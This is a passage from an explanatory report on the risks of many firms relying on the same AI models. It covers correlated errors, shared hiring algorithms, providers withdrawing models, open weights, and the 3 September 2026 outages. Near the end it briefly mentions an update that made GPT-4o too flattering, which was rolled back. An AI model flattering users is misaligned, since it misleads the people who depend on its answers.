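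*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The most accurate models would make the best team if their errors were independent, but errors are correlated, so a slightly weaker model that fails on different questions can add more than another strong one. Adding models eventually stops helping because the remaining questions are hard for all of them. A company can look for a good partner model by testing several candidates on a few hundred of its own past tasks with known answers and counting how often each one fails on the same tasks as the company's main model.

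A company can also use two models and switch to a safe fallback when they disagree, instead of having them vote. When Knight and Leveson were writing, the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling some of the moving surfaces on its wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew had other procedures for landing safely. Swedish State Railways used a similar system, in which a disagreement turned the signals red.

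The same approach works for AI models if a person can review the cases on which they disagree. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 percent of tasks, both are wrong on 6 percent, and in 60 percent of those cases they give the same wrong answer. Then 3.6 percent of tasks end in an unnoticed error, compared with 10 percent for one model alone, and a person has to review about 10 percent of tasks. Many businesses would find that worthwhile, but the unnoticed errors are the ones on which both models agree, and people are likely to trust those answers most. If the models failed independently, both would be wrong on only 1 percent of tasks, and with the same share of identical answers, 0.6 percent of tasks would end in an unnoticed error.

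To catch these errors, a company needs a check that doesn't rely on another model, such as running the code a model has written, comparing an invoice with the bank record, or looking up the article of Colombian law that an answer cites.

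## Hiring with one shared algorithm

Employers can't check most of their rejections the way they can check AI-written code by running it, because they never see how the people they turned away would have done the job. Many employers still leave the first round of rejections to software, often bought from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 used one vendor, HireVue, in 2023.

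Most of the harm in the earlier cases came from a flaw, a bad update or an owner's decision. Hiring is a way to test the stronger claim that sharing an algorithm does harm even when it works as intended. Employers might hire worse staff, or they might all reject the same applicants.

### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a simple model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to either firm, but neither knows exactly how much. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use the only vendor's ranking. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than either staff's, but both firms get the same one. The two staffs are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, each choosing the candidate it ranks highest among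 those still available, and candidates accept any offer.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two further conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the staff that both firms will choose, even though they would hire better people on average if both relied on their staff.

Suppose three candidates would earn either firm $100,000, $50,000 and nothing, respectively. The staff rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The results below come from the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

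| What the firms use | Average gain, firm using its staff | Average gain, firm using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their staff | $62,100 | – |
| One uses its staff, the other the algorithm | $61,400 | $63,900 |
| Both use the algorithm | – | $61,900 |

Each firm earns more by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both use it, and each earns about $200 less than if both had used their staff.

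The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If it uses the same list as its rival, it always gets the second name. If it makes a fresh list of equal accuracy, the top name may be the person its rival has just hired. The firm then takes the second name on its own list and does as well on average as it would have with the shared list. If the top name is someone else, the firm gets its first choice, who is usually better than a second choice. In the example, the firm hiring second gets $50,000 on average from a staff list it shares with its rival and $52,700 from a fresh one. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its favourite, the committee does better to rank the others afresh the next day than to hire the runner-up.

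This reasoning depends on two conditions. A ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second, even when an equally accurate ranking has a different first choice. The firm hiring second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, since the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but they fail in some others. In the Plackett-Luce model, which fills a ranking one place at a time, a fresh ranking gives the second firm no advantage over using its rival's. In one case with 15 candidates, the second firm did better with its rival's ranking than with a fresh one.

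The effect is also small. In the example, both firms adopt the algorithm and are worse off for it only if it ranks the best candidate first between 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. Above that range, both firms gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a loss of about 4 percent in one case with two firms. In a case with three firms, each firm's average gain fell only from 0.552 to 0.551.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that if each firm chooses its source of rankings in its own interest, any number of firms together still get at least half the value they could have had under the best arrangement. Some of the people firms would hire under that best arrangement already work for firms that hired earlier, so their value isn't lost. The rest were still available, and a firm that could have hired one by switching to another ranking must be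 doing about as well without switching. One of these two groups accounts for at least half of the best possible total.

The proof assumes that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, and that no candidate has negative value to a firm. For settings where a bad hire can cost a firm money, Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases in which sharing an algorithm turned an overall gain into a loss.

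### Many firms and many applicants

The loss can be larger when there are many firms and all of them have to use the shared ranking. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which a candidate gets a job if at least one firm scores them above its cutoff. With many independent firms, a strong candidate is almost certain to impress one of them, and the cutoff rises until weak candidates rarely meet it. Nearly all the jobs then go to the best candidates, even if each firm is a poor judge, unless firms sometimes make enormous errors, in which case the highest score mostly reflects luck. When firms share a score, a strong candidate has only one chance to score above the cutoff, rather than a separate chance at each firm.

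Successful applicants, however, do better under a shared score. Anyone accepted by one firm is accepted by all of them and can choose their favourite employer. Sending more applications also helps less, which benefits people who can't send many.

Kim and colleagues, whose comparison of models' mistakes appears in the previous section, tested these predictions by having 20 language models score real résumés. As predicted, applicants got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model. With one shared model, applying to 30 firms instead of one doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with about a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. Firms hired worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, also as predicted. But they hired best when each used one of the newest models, which were less varied than a random selection, so accuracy mattered more than variety here.

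### Shared training data and shared foundation models

Employers can make similar decisions even when their algorithms aren't identical. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether algorithms with parts in common tend to fail the same people. It compared the share of people whom every system failed with the share expected if the systems failed independently.

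Researchers tested shared training data using datasets such as records of German borrowers and the US census. For each dataset, they trained several models to predict different things about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. They compared models that all learned from the same people's records with models that each learned from their own random sample of the same size.

With some exceptions, models trained on the same records failed the same people more often than models trained on different records did. The error rates of the two groups of models were almost identical, so an employer that tracked only its own error rate would not have noticed the overlap. The overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only group averages could miss it.

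The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In one test, models had to tell from photographs of celebrities whether someone was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models were built on CLIP, a foundation model trained on a very large collection of images and text, while others learned only from the celebrity photographs. Bommasani and colleagues expected the models built on CLIP to fail on the same people more often, but the models trained only on the celebrity photographs did so instead. They suggest that these models had all learned the quirks of one small collection, and that CLIP's broader training made this less likely.

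In both this test and another on text, models failed together more often when the researchers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it than when they fine-tuned all its parameters. But the number of shared parameters doesn't explain this well. A method called BitFit changes less than 0.1 percent of the parameters, yet in the text test its models failed together no more often than fully fine-tuned ones.

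So two hiring products built on the same foundation model won't necessarily reject the same people. There is stronger evidence that shared training data makes failures more alike, but none of these tests involved hiring.

### Applicants whom nobody interviews

Kim and colleagues also simulated the screening stage. Up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share would have been 0.3 percent (0.75^20) if every firm had picked its quarter at random, and 75 percent if all had used the same model.

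Using several models therefore spread the interviews much more widely than using one. It made little difference whether the models came from one company or several. But random choice is an odd standard for judging a hiring system, because some of the résumés were probably a poor match for the job and independent human recruiters would have rejected them too. The 20 percent includes these applicants as well as any whom the models wrongly rejected.

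Bommasani and colleagues (2026) studied records of real job applications screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. On average, the models rejected 41.8 percent of applications.

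Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were rejected from all four. If the decisions had been independent, with the same average rejection rate, about 3 percent would have been. Among the 522 people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent, or about 20 applicants, were rejected from all ten. That is also more than chance predicts, but the number of applicants is small.

One likely cause is that applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days. A poor result counted in every application to a pymetrics employer during that period, even if each employer had a different model.

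For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company turned down was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the invented applicants were equally attractive on paper, while real applicants differ in ability, so some of the extra rejections at pymetrics may have gone to people unsuited to all the jobs. The researchers had no measure of suitability, so they couldn't tell how many.

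In a test of 939 applicants on 495 of the vendor's models, every applicant passed at least 52, so nobody was completely shut out. But an applicant would have to apply for about 25 related positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below one in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

### Why interviews and jobs give different answers

Raghavan, who helped prove the 2021 result, later co-wrote a defence of shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that who gets a job matters most, and that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten won't get one, however the firms rank them.

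They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. Nobody knows anything about the rankings in advance, so every order is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, it has six possible orders, and C is not hired in the two that put C last.

With independent rankings, the two firms' orders can combine in 6 × 6, or 36, ways. C gets no job if the first firm hires A and the other prefers B to C. The first firm ranks A top in two of its six orders, and the other prefers B to C in three of its six, which gives six combinations. C also gets no job if the first firm hires B and the other prefers A to C, which gives six more. The total is 12 out of 36, or one third, the same as the two out of six with a shared ranking.

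One person can get many interviews but take only one job. Suppose 60 people apply to 20 firms, and each firm has one job and time for 15 interviews. With a shared ranking, the same 15 people get all 300 interviews and 45 people get none. Those 15 can fill only 15 of the jobs, but if the other five firms then hire from further down the list, 20 people end up with jobs, as they would with independent rankings.

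This argument holds only if the five firms keep looking, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that some searches may fail because firms pursue the same candidates. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) found that firms can do much better if they use the shared score strategically than if they all interview the top scorers. If firms don't adapt, some jobs may stay empty for a while, and during that time the shared ranking does keep more people out of work.

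The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both studies led by Bommasani, thinks the interview stage is important in itself. In her view, an applicant has had a chance at a job only if a human considers them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the title when the season began. They accept that an interview can give an applicant practice or confidence even if it doesn't lead to a job, but think the benefit is usually small.

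### Who goes without

A shared algorithm can change which people go without jobs, even if the number of them stays the same. In the example with two firms, the best candidate gets no job 12.6 percent of the time when both firms use the algorithm, and 11.6 percent of the time when both use their staff.

A biased shared algorithm might also exclude a whole group. Ninety separate algorithms seem less likely to all rank the same group last, but a group can go without jobs even if none of them ranks it last. For example, a candidate whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that either a shared algorithm or separate ones can be worse for a group, depending on the algorithms' biases. Using several language models may be a weak protection, since *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that their biases are correlated and exclude some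 groups from hiring more than others.

A shared system may make discrimination easier to find. In the pymetrics study, one vendor's records let Bommasani and colleagues examine hundreds of positions separately and find disparities that the average over all positions had hidden. In about 11 percent of the positions they could test, the models selected Black applicants at less than four fifths of the rate for the most selected group, a gap that can prompt an investigation under American rules.

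The argument from a fixed number of jobs doesn't work for every decision an algorithm might make. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They extend the argument to loans because lenders have a certain amount of money to lend, but a lender that rejects most applicants can invest its money elsewhere. A shared algorithm could therefore reduce the number of people who get loans, as well as change who gets them.

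### Lost information and combined rankings

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously than the exclusion of applicants. In their simulations, firms hired from a pool of 1,000 candidates. The firms hired worst when they shared an ordinary ranking and better when they ranked candidates independently, because independent firms together know more about the candidates. They hired best when they shared a single ranking based on the average of all their scores, because each firm then used information from all the firms.

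But someone still has to produce the separate scores. If a vendor had to consult every firm's hiring managers, its software would save little work, and Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may defeat the purpose. They expect competition to help, because a firm will gain by hiring good people whom the shared ranking places too low. That incentive isn't always strong enough, since each firm in the two-firm example earned more by giving up its own ranking.

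They think the most compelling objection may be that a shared algorithm learns too little. If it undervalues a certain kind of candidate, no firm hires such people, and nobody discovers the mistake. Independent algorithms make different mistakes, so at least one firm is more likely to hire these candidates.

Hiring limits this problem, since firms can't all employ the same person and most have to go further down the list. Even so, when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, firms with independent rankings hired better people than firms with an ordinary shared ranking. Their records also showed more accurately who the best candidates were. Pooling the firms' initial information led to the best hiring. A vendor could also have its algorithm deliberately recommend some candidates whose quality is uncertain, but each employer would probably prefer that another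 took the risk.

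## When a model provider withdraws or restricts a model

A company that builds on an AI model can lose access to it even when nothing is wrong with the model or the servers, because the provider may retire the model or refuse to sell it to that company. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring leaves out this risk, since it assumes a firm can use the vendor's ranking for as long as it likes.

Google's removal of Manifest V2 was a similar decision, but Brave and Opera had a copy of the old code and could restore it. A company that accesses a model over the network can't do this because it has no copy of the model.

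### Windsurf and Claude, June 2025

The code editor Windsurf let programmers choose among models from several developers and recommended Anthropic's Claude models. At the start of June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it was ending nearly all the editor's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought the company, describes what happened next.

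Other companies also sold access to these models, but they couldn't supply enough at such short notice. Windsurf therefore stopped offering the two models to free and trial users. It also cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw paying users away from them. Anyone could still use Claude in Windsurf by connecting their own Anthropic account. This was the only way to use Anthropic's newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, in the editor.

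Anthropic reduced Windsurf's access to Claude 3.x models soon after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

Both reasons may be true, but the timing favours the first. OpenAI's deal collapsed in July, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought Windsurf on 14 July. Two days later all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, and a chip shortage is unlikely to have ended that same week.

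### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to choose the right version of GPT-5 for each question so that people wouldn't have to pick from a long menu. But many users preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some had come to rely on the model for company.

The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and within a week it was in their menus again. Free users had to stay with GPT-5. Companies that called GPT-4o from their own products never lost access to it.

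Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that newer models had gained some of the same warmth and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was, because free users couldn't choose it. If one user in 20 was a subscriber, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers.

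Developers had more time, about three months. In November 2025 OpenAI told those who used the model name "chatgpt-4o-latest" that the name would stop working in mid-February. The dated versions of GPT-4o remained available to them. Subscribers had no equivalent way to keep the model they talked to, because OpenAI had not published its weights.

### The Defense Department and Claude, 2026

The US Defense Department lost Claude by its own choice, after Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions on how the military could use it.

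Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security work but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

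Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its dates from a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the new wording, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September.

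Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work. The Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to stop by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). Anthropic was still willing to sell to these companies, but they lost the model for this work because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in which they had no part.

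In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department had tested replacement models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified systems. On 31 August, the department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an AI portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The US Department of Defense still missed its deadline. In mid-September it planned to move its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude. The move was delayed because so many systems contained Claude (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). One was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir, where Claude helped to sort and analyse intelligence.

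Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But the ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation.

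The Washington majority concluded that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Any customer who uses a hosted model takes a similar risk, since the provider can change the model or its filters. Unusually, this customer had the power to impose its response to that risk on other companies.

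On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued, among other things, that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two delays. Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to misuse a model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes both delays.

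*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development would be neither possible nor desirable, but that developers should slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the training delay.

Nobody had to switch models, because Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, stayed on sale along with the company's older models. The pause affects customers who had planned around a better model. They can wait or try a competitor's newer model, but they don't know when the pause will end, because that depends on how quickly the classifiers improve.

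Holding back a new model harms downstream companies much less than withdrawing one already in use, because no product depends on an unreleased model yet. This gives providers a practical reason, apart from safety itself, to test models before release.

### What changing models involves

Connecting a product to a different model may take only a few lines of code. Most of the work comes afterwards.

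A product's standing instructions often correct for one model's habits. If the old model's answers were too short, the product's maker may have told it to explain everything fully, and a wordier model may ramble when given the same instruction. Many products also pass the model's answer to another program. If that program accepts only a bare number and the new model puts a sentence in front of it, the program may fail. A company that fine-tuned the old model still has its training examples, but it has to pay to fine-tune the new one.

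The company then has to check whether the new model is good enough, which requires a way to tell whether each answer is right. Suppose the old model gets 95 percent of tasks right and the new one 92 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, the company must test each model on its own set of about 1,050 tasks. It needs fewer if both models do the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones.

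Even a new model with the same accuracy changes what customers experience. Suppose the old and new models each get 95 percent of tasks right, and both fail on the same 3 percent. After the switch, 2 percent of all tasks will newly fail, and another 2 percent will newly succeed. At 100,000 tasks a day, that makes 2,000 new failures a day. Customers have probably learned to work around the old failures, so they will notice the new ones more. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the number of new failures after a switch, though it also makes a second model less useful for checking the first.

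The price per token is also a poor predictor of the total cost. A model that costs 20 percent less per token but uses 50 percent more tokens costs 20 percent more per task.

The food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it might need six months to replace one model in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). This is one of the few public estimates of how long a replacement takes. Replacing the model in a simple chatbot should take much less time. But Windsurf had less than a week to switch, and developers who used "chatgpt-4o-latest" had three months. The Pentagon gave itself nearly six months and finished late.

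### Using several suppliers at once

A company can switch models faster if it uses more than one from the start. Windsurf's users could move to Gemini immediately because the editor already offered it.

Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), economists at the consulting firm Bates White, argue in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* that using several suppliers is much more common with AI than it was with browsers when Netscape and Microsoft competed in the 1990s. Most people then used a single browser because browsers all did much the same job. AI products differ more, so someone might use Claude for programming and ChatGPT for everyday conversation. The economists conclude that one company is less likely to take the whole AI market.

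Their evidence is thinner for businesses than for consumers. They cite a finding that only one in five AI users uses several apps. They also warn that companies may find it hard to leave a provider after building its model into their workflows, staff training and legal compliance. People who changed browsers, by comparison, lost little more than bookmarks and saved form entries.

The differences between AI products also make it harder for a company to replace one it loses. If a company uses Claude for programming because Claude is better at it, having ChatGPT as well doesn't fully make up for losing Claude. Browsers were closer substitutes, so a person who had two could lose either one without much trouble.

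Chan and colleagues point to another difference that helps explain the Windsurf case. Once a company has written a browser, another copy costs almost nothing, so Brave's use of Chromium doesn't leave Google with less of it. A hosted model, however, uses chips and electricity for every answer. A provider that is short of either has to turn some customers away or slow everyone down, and it may prefer to turn away a competitor.

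Cost also affects which companies can survive as second suppliers. Google designs its own AI chips and can pay for Gemini out of its search profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI buy much of their computing from outside companies, including competitors. Chan and colleagues expect the industry to consolidate into a few large providers. A product maker could then still use two or three models, but it would have fewer alternatives if one provider refused to serve it.

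### Open weights as an exit

A company that has downloaded a model's weights can't lose them the way Windsurf lost Claude, even if the developer abandons the model or goes bankrupt.

American companies already use open-weight models from China on a large scale. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation that cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the code editor Cursor. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assists in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

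The committees found that companies chose these models mainly because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination. The models also protected companies against a provider's withdrawal, but fear of being cut off had little to do with the choice.

In one respect, having a copy of Qwen is better for Airbnb than having a fork of Chromium would be. A browser that stops taking Google's updates soon becomes unsafe to use, whereas a model that summarises support calls will do so as well next year as it does today. The software that runs the model needs security updates, and the model's knowledge becomes outdated, but Airbnb could probably keep using the same version of Qwen for a long time.

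The problem is worse when a company eventually needs a better model. Brave's programmers can read Chromium's code and rewrite any part of it. Airbnb can fine-tune Qwen, but the weights don't show how to make a stronger model, and someone would have to pay for the computing, data and researchers. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A customer-service department won't spend that much to replace a model it got for free.

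So downloaded weights mainly give a company more time. In practice, when it needs a successor, it will still have to switch to another developer's model, but it can choose when. This depends on somebody continuing to publish good models. The committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Either change would leave existing copies working but make successors harder to find.

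### The security objection to Chinese weights

The committees compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. An intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing Chinese models could likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions.

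The committees acknowledge that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Their stronger objection is that the model may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. They also worry that a developer can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product, whose customers won't know where the model came from. This is a real problem, similar to the one software makers faced when they didn't know their products contained libwebp.

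The comparison with Huawei is less convincing on cost. Replacing a radio on a phone mast requires new equipment and a crew to install it. DoorDash's six-month figure was for a deeply embedded model, and the company kept records of which models it used. Replacing a model might take years across the whole economy, where many companies would first have to find out what they were running, but not at a company that already knows.

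The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If Congress agrees, some companies will have to stop using weights they already hold. Open weights protect a company from the developer's decisions, but a customer or government can still forbid it to use the model, as the Pentagon's contractors found with Claude.

### A duty to treat customers equally

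Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, propose a law to prevent cases like Windsurf's. They argue that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models that most new AI companies need while also selling products that compete with those companies. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude to makers of coding tools and has its own coding tool, Claude Code.

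One proposal would bar model providers from "unjust discrimination in pricing, speed, or quality of service". A provider could not cut off customers for competing with it, slow their service to favour its own products, or use their data to copy their products. American law has long put similar duties on railways and telephone companies.

A rule like this would matter most when capacity is short. Suppose a provider has 80 units of computing, but its own coding tool needs 40 and outside companies need 60. If the provider treats everyone equally, each gets 80 percent of what it needs. If it serves its own tool first, the tool gets all 40 units and the outside companies get the remaining 40, or 67 percent of what they need. Their users would see a slower product and might switch to the provider's tool without knowing why the other was slower.

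Ramzanali and Wheeler call Anthropic's decision a "kill switch", which overstates what happened. Windsurf still had some Claude capacity through other sellers, its users could use their own accounts, and Gemini was a usable substitute. But the decision clearly made Windsurf's product worse at a time that suited a competitor, so it is a fair example of what Ramzanali and Wheeler want to prevent.

The rule would be hard to enforce because a drop in quality, unlike a refusal to sell, is hard to prove. When faulty servers made Claude's answers worse in August 2025, Anthropic itself took weeks to notice. An outside company would struggle to show that a provider had made its model's answers slightly worse on purpose.

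A regulator would also have to decide which restrictions count as discrimination. A provider that forbids every customer to use its model for autonomous weapons treats them all alike, so the rule would probably allow such a ban. But Anthropic had already given national security customers looser terms than others, and a regulator would have to judge whether such exceptions were fair. A stricter law that made providers accept every lawful use would have given Hegseth what he demanded.

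### Cutting off access for safety

A provider sometimes needs to act quickly against a customer. If someone is using its model to break into hospital computer systems, a month's notice would let the attacks continue for another month. The provider may also discover that a model it has released is more dangerous than it thought, and want to withdraw it from everyone.

A developer cannot withdraw or restrict a model once its weights are public, so the supply is secure for criminals as well as for companies such as Airbnb. The House committees report that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers have no reason to use it.

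Ramzanali and Wheeler don't discuss an exception for safety, although the word "unjust" leaves room for one. A law would need to make the exception broad enough that a provider wouldn't hesitate to stop an attacker for fear of being sued, but narrow enough that it couldn't call any unwelcome competitor a safety risk. The two reasons Anthropic gave for cutting off Windsurf, that OpenAI planned to buy it and that computing capacity was short, wouldn't qualify.

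Amodei proposes legislation that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, but only through a "well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't decide arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports giving the government this power. But he thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable, because the science of measuring AI risk is still too weak to settle them.

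A similar process could apply to providers. A provider could cut off a suspected attacker at once, but would then have to give a regulator its evidence within a few days and restore access if the evidence was poor. A small company could still lose most of its customers during those days, so the law might also need to make providers compensate companies they wrongly cut off.

Withdrawing a model from everyone is a harder case, because thousands of harmless products may depend on it. The provider can reduce the damage by keeping an older, safer version available, as OpenAI did when it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Products would lose some ability but keep working while their makers tested a replacement.

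## The AI outages of 3 September 2026 and the rules for banks

Keeping an older model available helps customers only while the provider's servers are working. When they fail, customers need another provider. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at the same time, so many people found that their backup was down too. Banks face the same problem with the suppliers they share, and financial supervisors have written rules to deal with it.

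### The morning of 3 September

Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, and ChatGPT followed more than an hour later. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California.

| Service | Began | Ended | Where users saw errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | By 13:26 | 16:16 | Website, Claude Code, Cowork, API |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | Website, phone apps, X, API |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 14:43 | 15:17 for the main fault, 16:55 for the last errors | Several platforms |

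Other companies' products call AI models through an interface called an API, so the Claude and Grok outages also affected products with other names.

The times for Claude's outage come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status page. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives the start of Grok's outage, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that it lasted three hours and 37 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a routing error after about 34 minutes and then had a second period of errors. OpenAI closed its status entry at 16:55, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). All three services therefore had problems at the same time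 for at least 34 minutes, and possibly for an hour and a half.

None of the services failed completely. Anthropic's entry named Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), an anonymous blog post that draws partly on users' comments, also lists two older Opus models but says the smaller Claude Sonnet kept answering. Many people could continue sessions they had already opened. One person couldn't reach ChatGPT from a paid account but could open it in a private window without signing in.

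Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage when Walker (2026) covered the story that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway*. User reports are weak evidence during a large outage because people may blame the wrong service.

### Did Claude and Grok share a cause?

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed Grok's outage on its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its chips, but did not name them.

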